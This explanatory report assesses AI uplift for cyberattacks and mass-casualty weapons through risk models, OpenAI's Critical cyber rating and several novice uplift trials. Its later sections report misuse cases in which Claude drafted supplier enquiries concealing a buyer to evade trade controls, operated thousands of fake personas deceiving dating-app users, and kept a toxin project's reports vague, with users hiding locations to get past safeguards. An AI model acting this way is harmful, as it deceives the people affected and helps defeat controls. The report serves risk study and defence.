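Invented figures for ransomware against small companies show how the factors combine. Suppose that, without AI, ten groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $5 million a year. With AI there are 12 groups, each making 25 attempts, with a 6% success rate and $550,000 in damage per success:

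**12 groups × 25 attempts × 6% × $550,000 = $9.9 million a year**

The expected harm has almost doubled, although no factor has risen by more than a quarter. Uncertainty about the factors multiplies in the same way. If each of the four increases could be anything from zero to twice its size in this example, the expected harm could range from $5 million to about $17.6 million.

Murray and colleagues handled this uncertainty with repeated random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from an estimator's range, choosing likelier values more often, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times shows how widely the total could vary and which totals are most likely.

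In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

Murray and colleagues' comparison with the best AI of the time is already out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved about 60% of Cybench, a benchmark that no longer challenges the leading models. The estimates may be too high because the risk models assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI and that safeguards don't interfere. The benchmarks also don't test how well a model can trick people, so the estimates for phishing depend on scores for a different skill.

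The human and simulated experts largely agreed about the chance that an attack would succeed. But the simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap widened as the tasks became harder. They were also more certain than the humans, but nobody has measured the true values to show whether they were more accurate. The seven-in-nine result depends mostly on these simulated experts. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

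The results are also in dollars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure could kill people, but measured only economic harm so that they could compare all nine scenarios. Their totals cannot be converted into deaths at a fixed rate, because NotPetya cost over $10 billion without a known death, while attacks on hospitals that did far less financial damage killed dozens of people. Estimating deaths would also require knowing, for each scenario, at least the chance that backups fail and how long recovery takes.

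### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Skill at finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) expresses the hope that defenders will use models to find and deal with flaws first. Defenders have the program's source code and permission to test it, they don't need to hide, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. OpenAI began reporting the two previously unknown flaws from GPT-6 Astra's exploitation test to the software's maintainers. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, finding them faster could eventually leave attackers with very few, provided that new code doesn't add more.

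A software flaw remains usable on each computer until its owner installs the fix. McGlave and colleagues note that hospitals may not update their older software often enough, and ransomware groups often rely on flaws that are already public. Most hospitals also have profit margins in the low single digits, which leaves little to spend on security. Factories and power companies may keep equipment for decades and have to stop work to update it. Regulation is also slow. Paubox reports that a proposed American rule to make several basic protections mandatory for healthcare organisations is now due in July 2027.

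Faster discovery could even increase the risk to an organisation that is slow to update. Suppose a hospital installs a repair 180 days after its release, and attackers need 30 days from the release to learn how to use the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 150 days. If a model lets attackers do this in one day, the exposure rises to 179 days, however quickly the software's maker produced the repair. A model could also help the hospital, for instance by checking whether an update would disrupt its other systems, but someone would still have to pay for the work and take the machines out of use.

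Safeguards can also slow defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to initially obstruct legitimate security work more than it would like. It is giving advanced access to a small group of testers before expanding it to more defenders. This gives some defenders a head start, but an organisation would gain little from it if it takes longer to patch its systems than open models take to catch up.

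The balance between attackers and defenders will probably vary by target. Browsers and phones that update themselves could become safer even as attackers improve. Hospitals and industrial sites, where an intrusion is most likely to kill people, could become easier to attack. Deaths could therefore rise even if the total number of successful attacks fell.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

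OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of cyber capability that require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that a model reaches the "High" level if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers. A model also qualifies if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites that are meant to have real-world effects.

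A model is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish. Critical differs from High mainly in requiring the model to defeat more protected systems with less human help.

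On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By 1 September it had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had only reached High. In explaining the decision, OpenAI emphasised Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system in the expert-led tests, and its large improvement over Sol.

OpenAI's description of what Astra can do closely matches the first condition, which requires success against "many" systems. However, its published examples involve very few products, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. OpenAI also used private tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it had. When the evidence is close, there is good reason to choose the stricter rating, because choosing it mistakenly causes some delay and inconvenience, whereas a mistaken High rating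 could have put a more dangerous model on sale with weaker protection.

The rating is a judgement about what Astra can do to computers. Even NotPetya fell far short of the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. None of the tests OpenAI describes examined whether a hospital could keep treating patients using paper records or a power company could restore supply by hand. Astra could therefore meet the definition of Critical even if no one had shown that it could cause deaths on that scale.

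OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, then concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September, two days after the rating. The version for general use came with restrictions on advanced cyber work.

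## Whether models help novices plan mass-casualty weapons

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are designed to kill people, whereas a computer intrusion does so only if backups fail and recovery is slow. But it is hard to make such a weapon work, and terrorists and other non-state groups have mostly failed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database with 518 chemical, biological and radiological plots in which someone apparently meant to carry out a release. Only 11 of these caused 100 or more casualties, and all 11 were chemical.

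A model that explains science well could make such plots more likely to succeed if the other plotters failed because they didn't understand the science, but it would matter much less if they lacked materials, money or nerve. Researchers can't let people build weapons to find out, so they use three kinds of indirect test. In planning trials, volunteers write a plan and experts rate it. In computer-based studies, volunteers solve biology problems. In laboratory trials, they do practical work. A model that helps volunteers more than internet search does in one kind of test may not do so in another.

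### Early planning trials

In a trial that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use only the internet and others to use a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large in about 64% of such trials. But a trial with 15 teams can miss quite a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

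OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students. According to Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage, which was not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts the same year and found no significant advantage either.

Anthropic's next trial, in 2025, gave a different result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

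With groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the average a lot, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for this trial. The ratio also doesn't show how good the plans were, since a plan that scores 2.5 times as high as a very poor one may still lack most of what it needs.

### Amazon's trial with 527 people

Gupta and colleagues' own study, which they ran for Amazon, is far larger. It had 527 participants and covered all four kinds of weapon. The researchers tested a model that Amazon had not yet released, under a false name to hide whose it was.

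Gupta and colleagues wanted novices who knew just enough to act on a model's advice. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum. The researchers reasoned that someone with no science background could not use the advice and that an expert would not need it. The assumption about experts is debatable, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

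Everyone worked from a scenario that fixed the target and the budget. Outside the nuclear domain, the goal was at least 100 casualties. The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups of roughly equal size:

- The treatment group planned with the model from the start.
- The control group planned with internet search and no model.
- The crossover group spent six hours planning without the model, then came back on a second day and spent four hours revising the same plans with it.

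The researchers measured how much the model helped with planning from scratch by comparing the treatment group's plans with those that the other two groups had written on the first day. They measured how much it helped with revising by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after the second day. The second comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so the plans may have improved simply because their writers had a night to think and another four hours to work.

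At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security then scored each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If their scores were far apart, the researchers brought in another expert. The technical experts rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The security specialists judged whether the authorities would stop the plot. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

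Before the scoring, Gupta and colleagues set a rule for what would count as "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the difference between groups had to be statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons, and at least 10% of the scale (ten percentage points on a measure that runs from 0% to 100%). Both conditions had to hold for planning from scratch and for revising. The minimum size rules out differences that are real but trivial, which a large trial can easily detect.

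| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of successful delivery | Success rate in past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The estimates in the third column are for plans that people made with the model, and come from whichever panel was more pessimistic. The nuclear estimates cover acquiring and moving material, not using a weapon.

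Only the radiological domain met the rule. The gain was clearest in the technical ratings of plans people wrote from scratch. In the chemical domain, the model did not improve the science, but the security ratings of revised plans came close to the threshold. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved plans in one comparison and significantly worsened them in the other, so a trial that made only one comparison could have led to the wrong conclusion.

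The experts' percentages are less reliable than the differences between groups. For radiological plans, the more pessimistic panel put the chance of delivery at 23% and the chance of mass casualties at 21%, which implies that nearly every attack carried out would cause mass casualties. In the database, three of 42 radiological plots led to an attack and none caused 100 casualties. The experts may have overestimated the plans' chances, or the scenarios may have been more ambitious than most real plots. Either way, the error should affect all groups' plans about equally, so it largely cancels out when the researchers compare them.

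Amazon then trained the model further on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated the filters around it. When the researchers tested the model again under the same rule, it no longer exceeded the threshold. This suggests that the new safeguards worked on people like these participants, but it doesn't show that the underlying information was gone from the model. Amazon was also judging its own product by a rule its staff had helped write, although they fixed the rule before they saw the results.

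### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

In all four domains, the model passed a separate test of whether it could teach like an expert. Passing required at least 10% of the material to match what an experienced teacher with a doctorate would provide, and the lowest share in any domain was 19%. Yet the model did not materially help its users in three of the four domains.

The teaching test compares the model with a human expert, while the uplift test compares a person using the model with a person using a search engine. An excellent explanation from the model adds little if a textbook or website explains the subject equally well. Good teaching about one stage of a plan also doesn't help with a stage the novice neglects, and a novice may not know which advice matters. In the biological domain, four-fifths of the material fell short of expert level anyway.

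The rule itself provides another reason. The technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of successful delivery. Even if the plans made without it had scored zero, the increase would have been seven percentage points, short of the ten that the rule required, so biological uplift could not have counted as material on that measure. An increase from 2% to 7% would more than triple the expected number of successful attacks, all else being equal, but it would still be immaterial under the rule.

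Gupta and colleagues also scored accuracy and completeness. Those scores had room to rise by a tenth of the scale, but biological plans did not meet the rule on either measure. The finding of no material uplift is therefore reasonable evidence that the model did not make novices' biological plans much better. It is weaker evidence that the model did not change small chances of success, which matter most when the outcome would be a catastrophe.

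### Problems that need only a computer

The largest reported gains come from work people can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had a scientific background and could program, mostly did one long problem each, either with models or without. Those with models could use several at once and check one against another.

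After statistical adjustment, models raised novices' accuracy in the study from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Novices with a model still got most of the problems wrong. The study's summary reports that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

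On some tests, novices using models outscored experts. In a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while expert virologists scored 22%. But the experts had no model and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and in many cases the novices had probably passed on what a model told them, so the result doesn't show that they knew more virology than the experts. On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices using models.

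Models made no clear difference on one set of problems, a long virology exercise on which novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific article, and they suspect that sparing novices the search for it removed much of what a model could contribute. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

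Safeguards did little to stop participants from getting answers. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. But safeguards may be less likely to block test questions than requests for help with a weapon, so this figure probably overstates how easily someone planning an attack would get answers.

The participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. In a laboratory, unlike in a quiz, overconfidence can lead to weeks of work based on a mistake.

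### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, only tiny trials had tested whether models help people do practical work. One by Anthropic had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped. Another had ten participants and its results suggested that AI did help, but it was far too small to be conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five practical tasks that together modelled a virology project. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour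 sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and could not ask anyone for help.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped because the work was harder than expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore claims only "some confidence there was not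 a large effect".

Other results suggest that models helped a little. On one core task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them.

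Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without them. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74, a moderate reduction, and 2.62, a large increase (the 95% credible interval). They estimated a chance of about 86% that models help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

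The same analysis estimated an improvement of only 1.32 times for the three core tasks together. If three steps were independent, an improvement of 1.42 times at each would make success at all three almost 2.9 times as likely. The combined improvement was probably smaller because people who can do the hardest task can mostly do the others too.

The participants' opinions are consistent with a modest effect. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

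### Hands or bad advice

Many readers took the trial as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. If a lack of it stopped the novices, improving the written advice would not have helped them much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one task that began with a decision people could make at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached that point as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the practical work seemed to be the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part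 could have been as high as 41%.

The true rate for an average novice is probably lower, because the 29 who made the right choice may have been more careful or more able than the rest. Even so, the reanalysis shows that wrong advice caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

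Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on lab inexperience for security, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse require only foundational skills. Hong and colleagues' data partly support this. They had expected one core task to be hard to do without a teacher, yet more than half of the group without models managed it. But fewer than 10% of all participants completed all three core tasks in eight weeks of paid work in a fully equipped laboratory. Inexperience is still a considerable obstacle to complicated projects, though it may not prevent simple ones.

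### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, since RAND's 2024 trial tested models from 2023 and Anthropic's tested one from 2025. But Zhang's and Hong's teams used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. One team found a large improvement, while the other found none on its main outcome.

The laboratory trial's low statistical power cannot fully explain that gap either. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, as they did for the computer-based problems, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded. Only four did, so the effect in the laboratory was almost certainly smaller.

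A better explanation is that laboratory work differs from answering test questions. Someone taking a test can get full marks by copying a model's reply, but someone in a laboratory has to carry out the reply by hand and notice if something has gone wrong. An early mistake in the laboratory can also ruin every later step, which doesn't happen on a test where each question is separate.

The most positive and most negative planning results, from Anthropic and Amazon respectively, may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic reported the ratio between scores, while Amazon required a minimum difference between them. If a score rose from 5% to 12.65%, Anthropic's method would give an uplift of 2.53 times, while Amazon's would give 7.65 points, too few to count as material. Anthropic's participants also had up to two days and a model without safeguards, and planned only how to acquire a weapon.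 Amazon's had six hours to plan from scratch and had to cover production and delivery too. Nobody has scored the same plans with both methods, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

All these studies also stop well before an attack. The planners never tried to carry out their plans. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and its supplies, split the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so their trial does not show whether the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or finished a whole project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. She says a person would still have to obtain materials, make and test a weapon, and release it. She also says the risk of the whole pathway is very hard to test.

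Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a similar view among the forecasters who had predicted the laboratory trial's results. They thought that if a future repeat found that models made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Presumably they expected many potential attackers to fail at something other than laboratory work, or never to try. A doubling would still be serious if the starting risk were substantial, but nobody knows what that risk is.

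### What Anthropic concludes about newer models

Developers have to decide how to release their models before anyone can run another eight-week trial. Anthropic divides the danger into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The trials with novices provide evidence about CB-1 but very little about CB-2.

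Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic calls this a conservative choice and acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident a model has crossed the line. It made the same choice for Claude Opus 5 in July. On the virology test in which Zhang's novices scored 28% with mid-2025 models, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% by itself, although Anthropic has since updated its version of the test. Mythos 5.1 also narrowly passed Anthropic's mark for notable ability on two longer virology exercises. These scores suggest the older trials may understate what a novice could do with a current model, but they cannot show by how much.

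Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with a version of the model that mostly did not refuse, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The specialists rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the model towards those scenarios.

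The model often got quantities badly wrong, presented guesses as figures and told people that practical obstacles would not be a problem. It usually corrected itself if someone objected. Reviewers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This is a reason to expect the model to help novices less than its test scores might suggest. Anthropic's science fellows, who also took part, had to draw on their training to get useful answers, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

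Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the decision. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, worked on a problem in protecting crops from disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Replacing specialists is close to what CB-2 describes, but the exercise involved a defensive problem and only five teams, and no team worked without the model for comparison.

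Anthropic holds its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, in its independent review, notes how much the decision depends on evaluations that people have to carry out. These are slow and expensive to repeat for each new model, and a few experts can disagree in their ratings as sharply as the three chemists did.

Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 include filters that check conversations as they happen, restrictions on who can use the model without those filters, and security against theft of its weights. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible. Its safeguards don't apply to other companies' models. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that they were about as capable as the leading closed ones and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

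Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3 to assess the added risk. The trial had no group with only internet access, so it cannot show how much either model helps a novice. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

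## Where persuasion and hacking could enter a weapons plan

Amazon's researchers gave every volunteer in their planning trial a target and a budget. A real plotter also needs things that no written answer can provide, such as skilled colleagues, goods that companies don't sell to just anyone, and sometimes unpublished research. Persuasion and hacking could get these from other people, so a model good at both might help with a weapon even if it taught its user no science.

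A language model could contribute to a weapons plan by helping someone steal research or designs, deceive suppliers, recruit skilled people or weaken the emergency response to an attack. There are recorded cases of theft and of deceiving suppliers, though they did not involve mass-casualty weapons. The evidence on recruitment is indirect and comes from experiments and other kinds of deception. The claim about emergency response rests only on an argument that combines findings from separate fields.

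### Stealing research and designs

The closest case of theft involves the espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, which parts it contained and who supplied them. It also learned about one of the company's unannounced products.

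Attackers who use a model can therefore steal weapons technology and make sense of it. But the stolen technology was for drones, which are conventional weapons, and Anthropic does not report that anyone built anything with it. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports about the group Midnight Blizzard, which was breaking into governments and companies long before it had a useful model, so the group might have managed this theft without one.

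Stolen files would probably help less with a biological weapon than with a drone, because biologists publish much of their work, while a drone company keeps its software secret. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had internet access and still failed, because they chose unsuitable approaches or could not do the practical work. Unpublished results would help a team of specialists more, but such a team is likely to work for a state that has its own spies.

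A plotter could also use hacking to get a model without safeguards. One criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased version of Claude but did not get it. Plotters have less reason to try this when they can use open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove.

### Deceiving suppliers

In the procurement case, a user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Anthropic found that this person used Claude to seek goods with both civilian and military uses, including German magnetic sensors, oxygen systems for aircrews and several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft. Claude drafted enquiries in three languages that concealed who the goods were for. In briefings to the bureau's director, the user described the aim as evading European trade controls.

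The procurement was not for a mass-casualty weapon, and Anthropic classes the case under conventional weapons. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably the Russian government and defence industry, but could not confirm this for every order. It also doesn't establish how many of the goods arrived, though according to the records, one order had already shipped.

Claude mostly did office work. It helped the manager compare prices for about 40 items per tender, combine spreadsheets and write to suppliers. Russia already had covert import networks, and the manager asked Claude to explain one of them. The case is therefore better evidence that Claude saves labour than that it provides a new ability. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane by itself, which suggests that such use is hard to detect.

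The closest experiment to deceiving a supplier is the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues, in which emails written by a model got about as many clicks as emails written by human experts. A supplier is probably harder to deceive than someone who only has to click a link, which takes little effort, because a company that sells something dangerous can ask for a licence and refuse the sale.

Experts regard the supply chain as a good place to stop a plot. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists two such priority measures: enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, and requiring checks before companies make DNA to order. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

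If difficulty getting materials holds most plotters back, then deceiving a supplier would help them more than further scientific instruction. That difficulty is usually a reason for reassurance, but it can also be a reason for concern. How much a model would help with that deception depends on how carefully suppliers check their customers, and the Russian case doesn't test that for the most dangerous materials.

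Nuclear material seems especially hard to keep hidden. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and the material was recovered in 19 of them. The database can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

### Five cases of biological research

In five other cases, users deceived Anthropic, the supplier of Claude. Scientists used the model from countries where the company does not offer it, and they or the services they relied on hid their locations.

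| Research | What Claude did | Effect of Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity, planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped to plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
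| A catalogue of animal venoms, intended for new medicines | Helped to build the catalogue and design variants | Little |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Little |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it reports no completed weapon. It withholds the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot investigate for themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the military institute meant to turn its virus into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing that kind of research.

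Scientists disagree about how alarming the cases are. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* collects some of their reactions. The virologist Kristian Andersen described the work as basic research. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence, said it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson objects that conscientious researchers don't hide their identities or try to get around safeguards.

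However, a scientist with innocent aims would also have had to hide their location to use Claude from one of these countries. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The hidden locations are therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme. The toxin researcher also told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxin and viral proteins the project involved, which is harder to explain this way, although scientists sometimes keep their work secret for commercial or academic reasons.

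Unlike a lone novice, these scientists already had training and funding, and at least some apparently had access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic does not describe them needing to recruit anyone or break into a computer. It judged that Claude's help with the bird flu research was mostly clerical, although the models in the other cases were sometimes more capable. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist whom Wain-Hobson quotes, thought scientists could have managed all five cases without AI, but said that AI puts such methods within reach of more people.

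The cases show how hard it is to keep determined users away from a model. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service that the military institute's virologists used, but the service's operator returned within days, and the virus research continued to advance.

### Recruiting skilled people

A plotter who needs a specialist could persuade one to join, trick one into helping or use a model to do the specialist's work.

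The best evidence on open persuasion comes from the experiments in which models got people to sign petitions and donate money. These were small acts for legal causes, whereas joining a plot to kill people could mean prison or death. The extra signatures also came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition. Very few scientists would already sympathise with mass murder, and anyone else the plotter approached might call the police.

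A specialist who doesn't know the real purpose of a project has less reason to refuse to work on it. Anthropic mentions a precedent, the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, once its second-in-command, said that some scientists learned the truth only after a promotion. But Biopreparat had the resources of a superpower, including institutes where people could have real careers. A group could use a model to write convincing job adverts, but it would still need a real laboratory.

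Language models have already deceived people on a large scale on dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters run by Claude talking to at least 25,000 people on a network of apps that claimed all their users were human. The operator still had to pay real people to make video calls, and its software tracked which users had become suspicious. These victims were paying for messages, whereas a scientist tricked into helping with a weapon would have to do months of skilled work. The scientist would have more time to notice that something was wrong, and would know what questions to ask.

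The Yemeni case in Anthropic's report suggests that a group may not need to recruit. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while it developed guided rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket and, within hours, asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. The members already had hardware and expertise, so Claude filled one gap in an existing team. For such a group, a model's technical knowledge could be more useful than its ability to persuade, though no model can yet replace a person who does the physical work in a laboratory.

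### Weakening the emergency response

A weapons attack kills fewer people if hospitals can treat the victims and the public follows good advice, so a plotter might use hacking or misinformation to raise the death toll. Ransomware attacks on hospitals raised the death rate by about a third among patients already admitted when the attack began, and misleading stories on Facebook made Americans less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Neither finding involved a weapon, and nobody in Anthropic's weapons and biology cases tried to disrupt an emergency response, so combining these methods with a weapons attack remains hypothetical.

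In the formula from Murray and colleagues, a weaker response to an attack raises the damage per success but doesn't change the chance of success. If medical care would prevent half of the deaths from a chemical attack, losing all of that care would double the number of deaths, but only if the weapon worked. The disruption would also have to come at the right time, since most patients would need help within hours.

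False claims can do more harm when a disease is contagious, because each unprotected person may infect others and the claims have weeks or months to spread. War on the Rocks calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against biological risks from AI. Wain-Hobson approvingly quotes an expert who worries about advances in AI at a time when medicine depends on foreign suppliers and people are losing trust in public health institutions. That distrust would make any outbreak more dangerous, but it began before language models, and no study has measured how much a model would add to it during a deliberate attack.

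### What Amazon's two sets of scores can show

If deception and persuasion helped people plan a weapon, the benefit should appear more in the practical side of their plans than in the science. Amazon's study is useful here because Gupta and colleagues had the two sides scored separately. Technical experts scored the science, and security specialists scored the rest, including whether the plotter could carry out the non-scientific steps.

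The model's effects on the two were often unrelated. The security ratings of revised chemical plans came close to the threshold for material uplift but did not meet it. This is weak evidence that a model can improve a plan without teaching its user any more science, though the extra day of work may explain some of the gain. Gupta and colleagues think this kind of help matters most for nuclear smuggling, and that scientific help matters more for chemical and biological weapons.

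The two panels' estimates of the chance of successful delivery differed most for biological plans made with the model. The security specialists' average was 25% and the technical experts' was 7%, presumably because the technical experts saw scientific problems that the security specialists missed. If the technical experts were right, a plotter who became much better at deceiving people would still probably fail. For radiological plans the averages were almost the same, at 25% and 23%, so there is less sign that science was the main obstacle.

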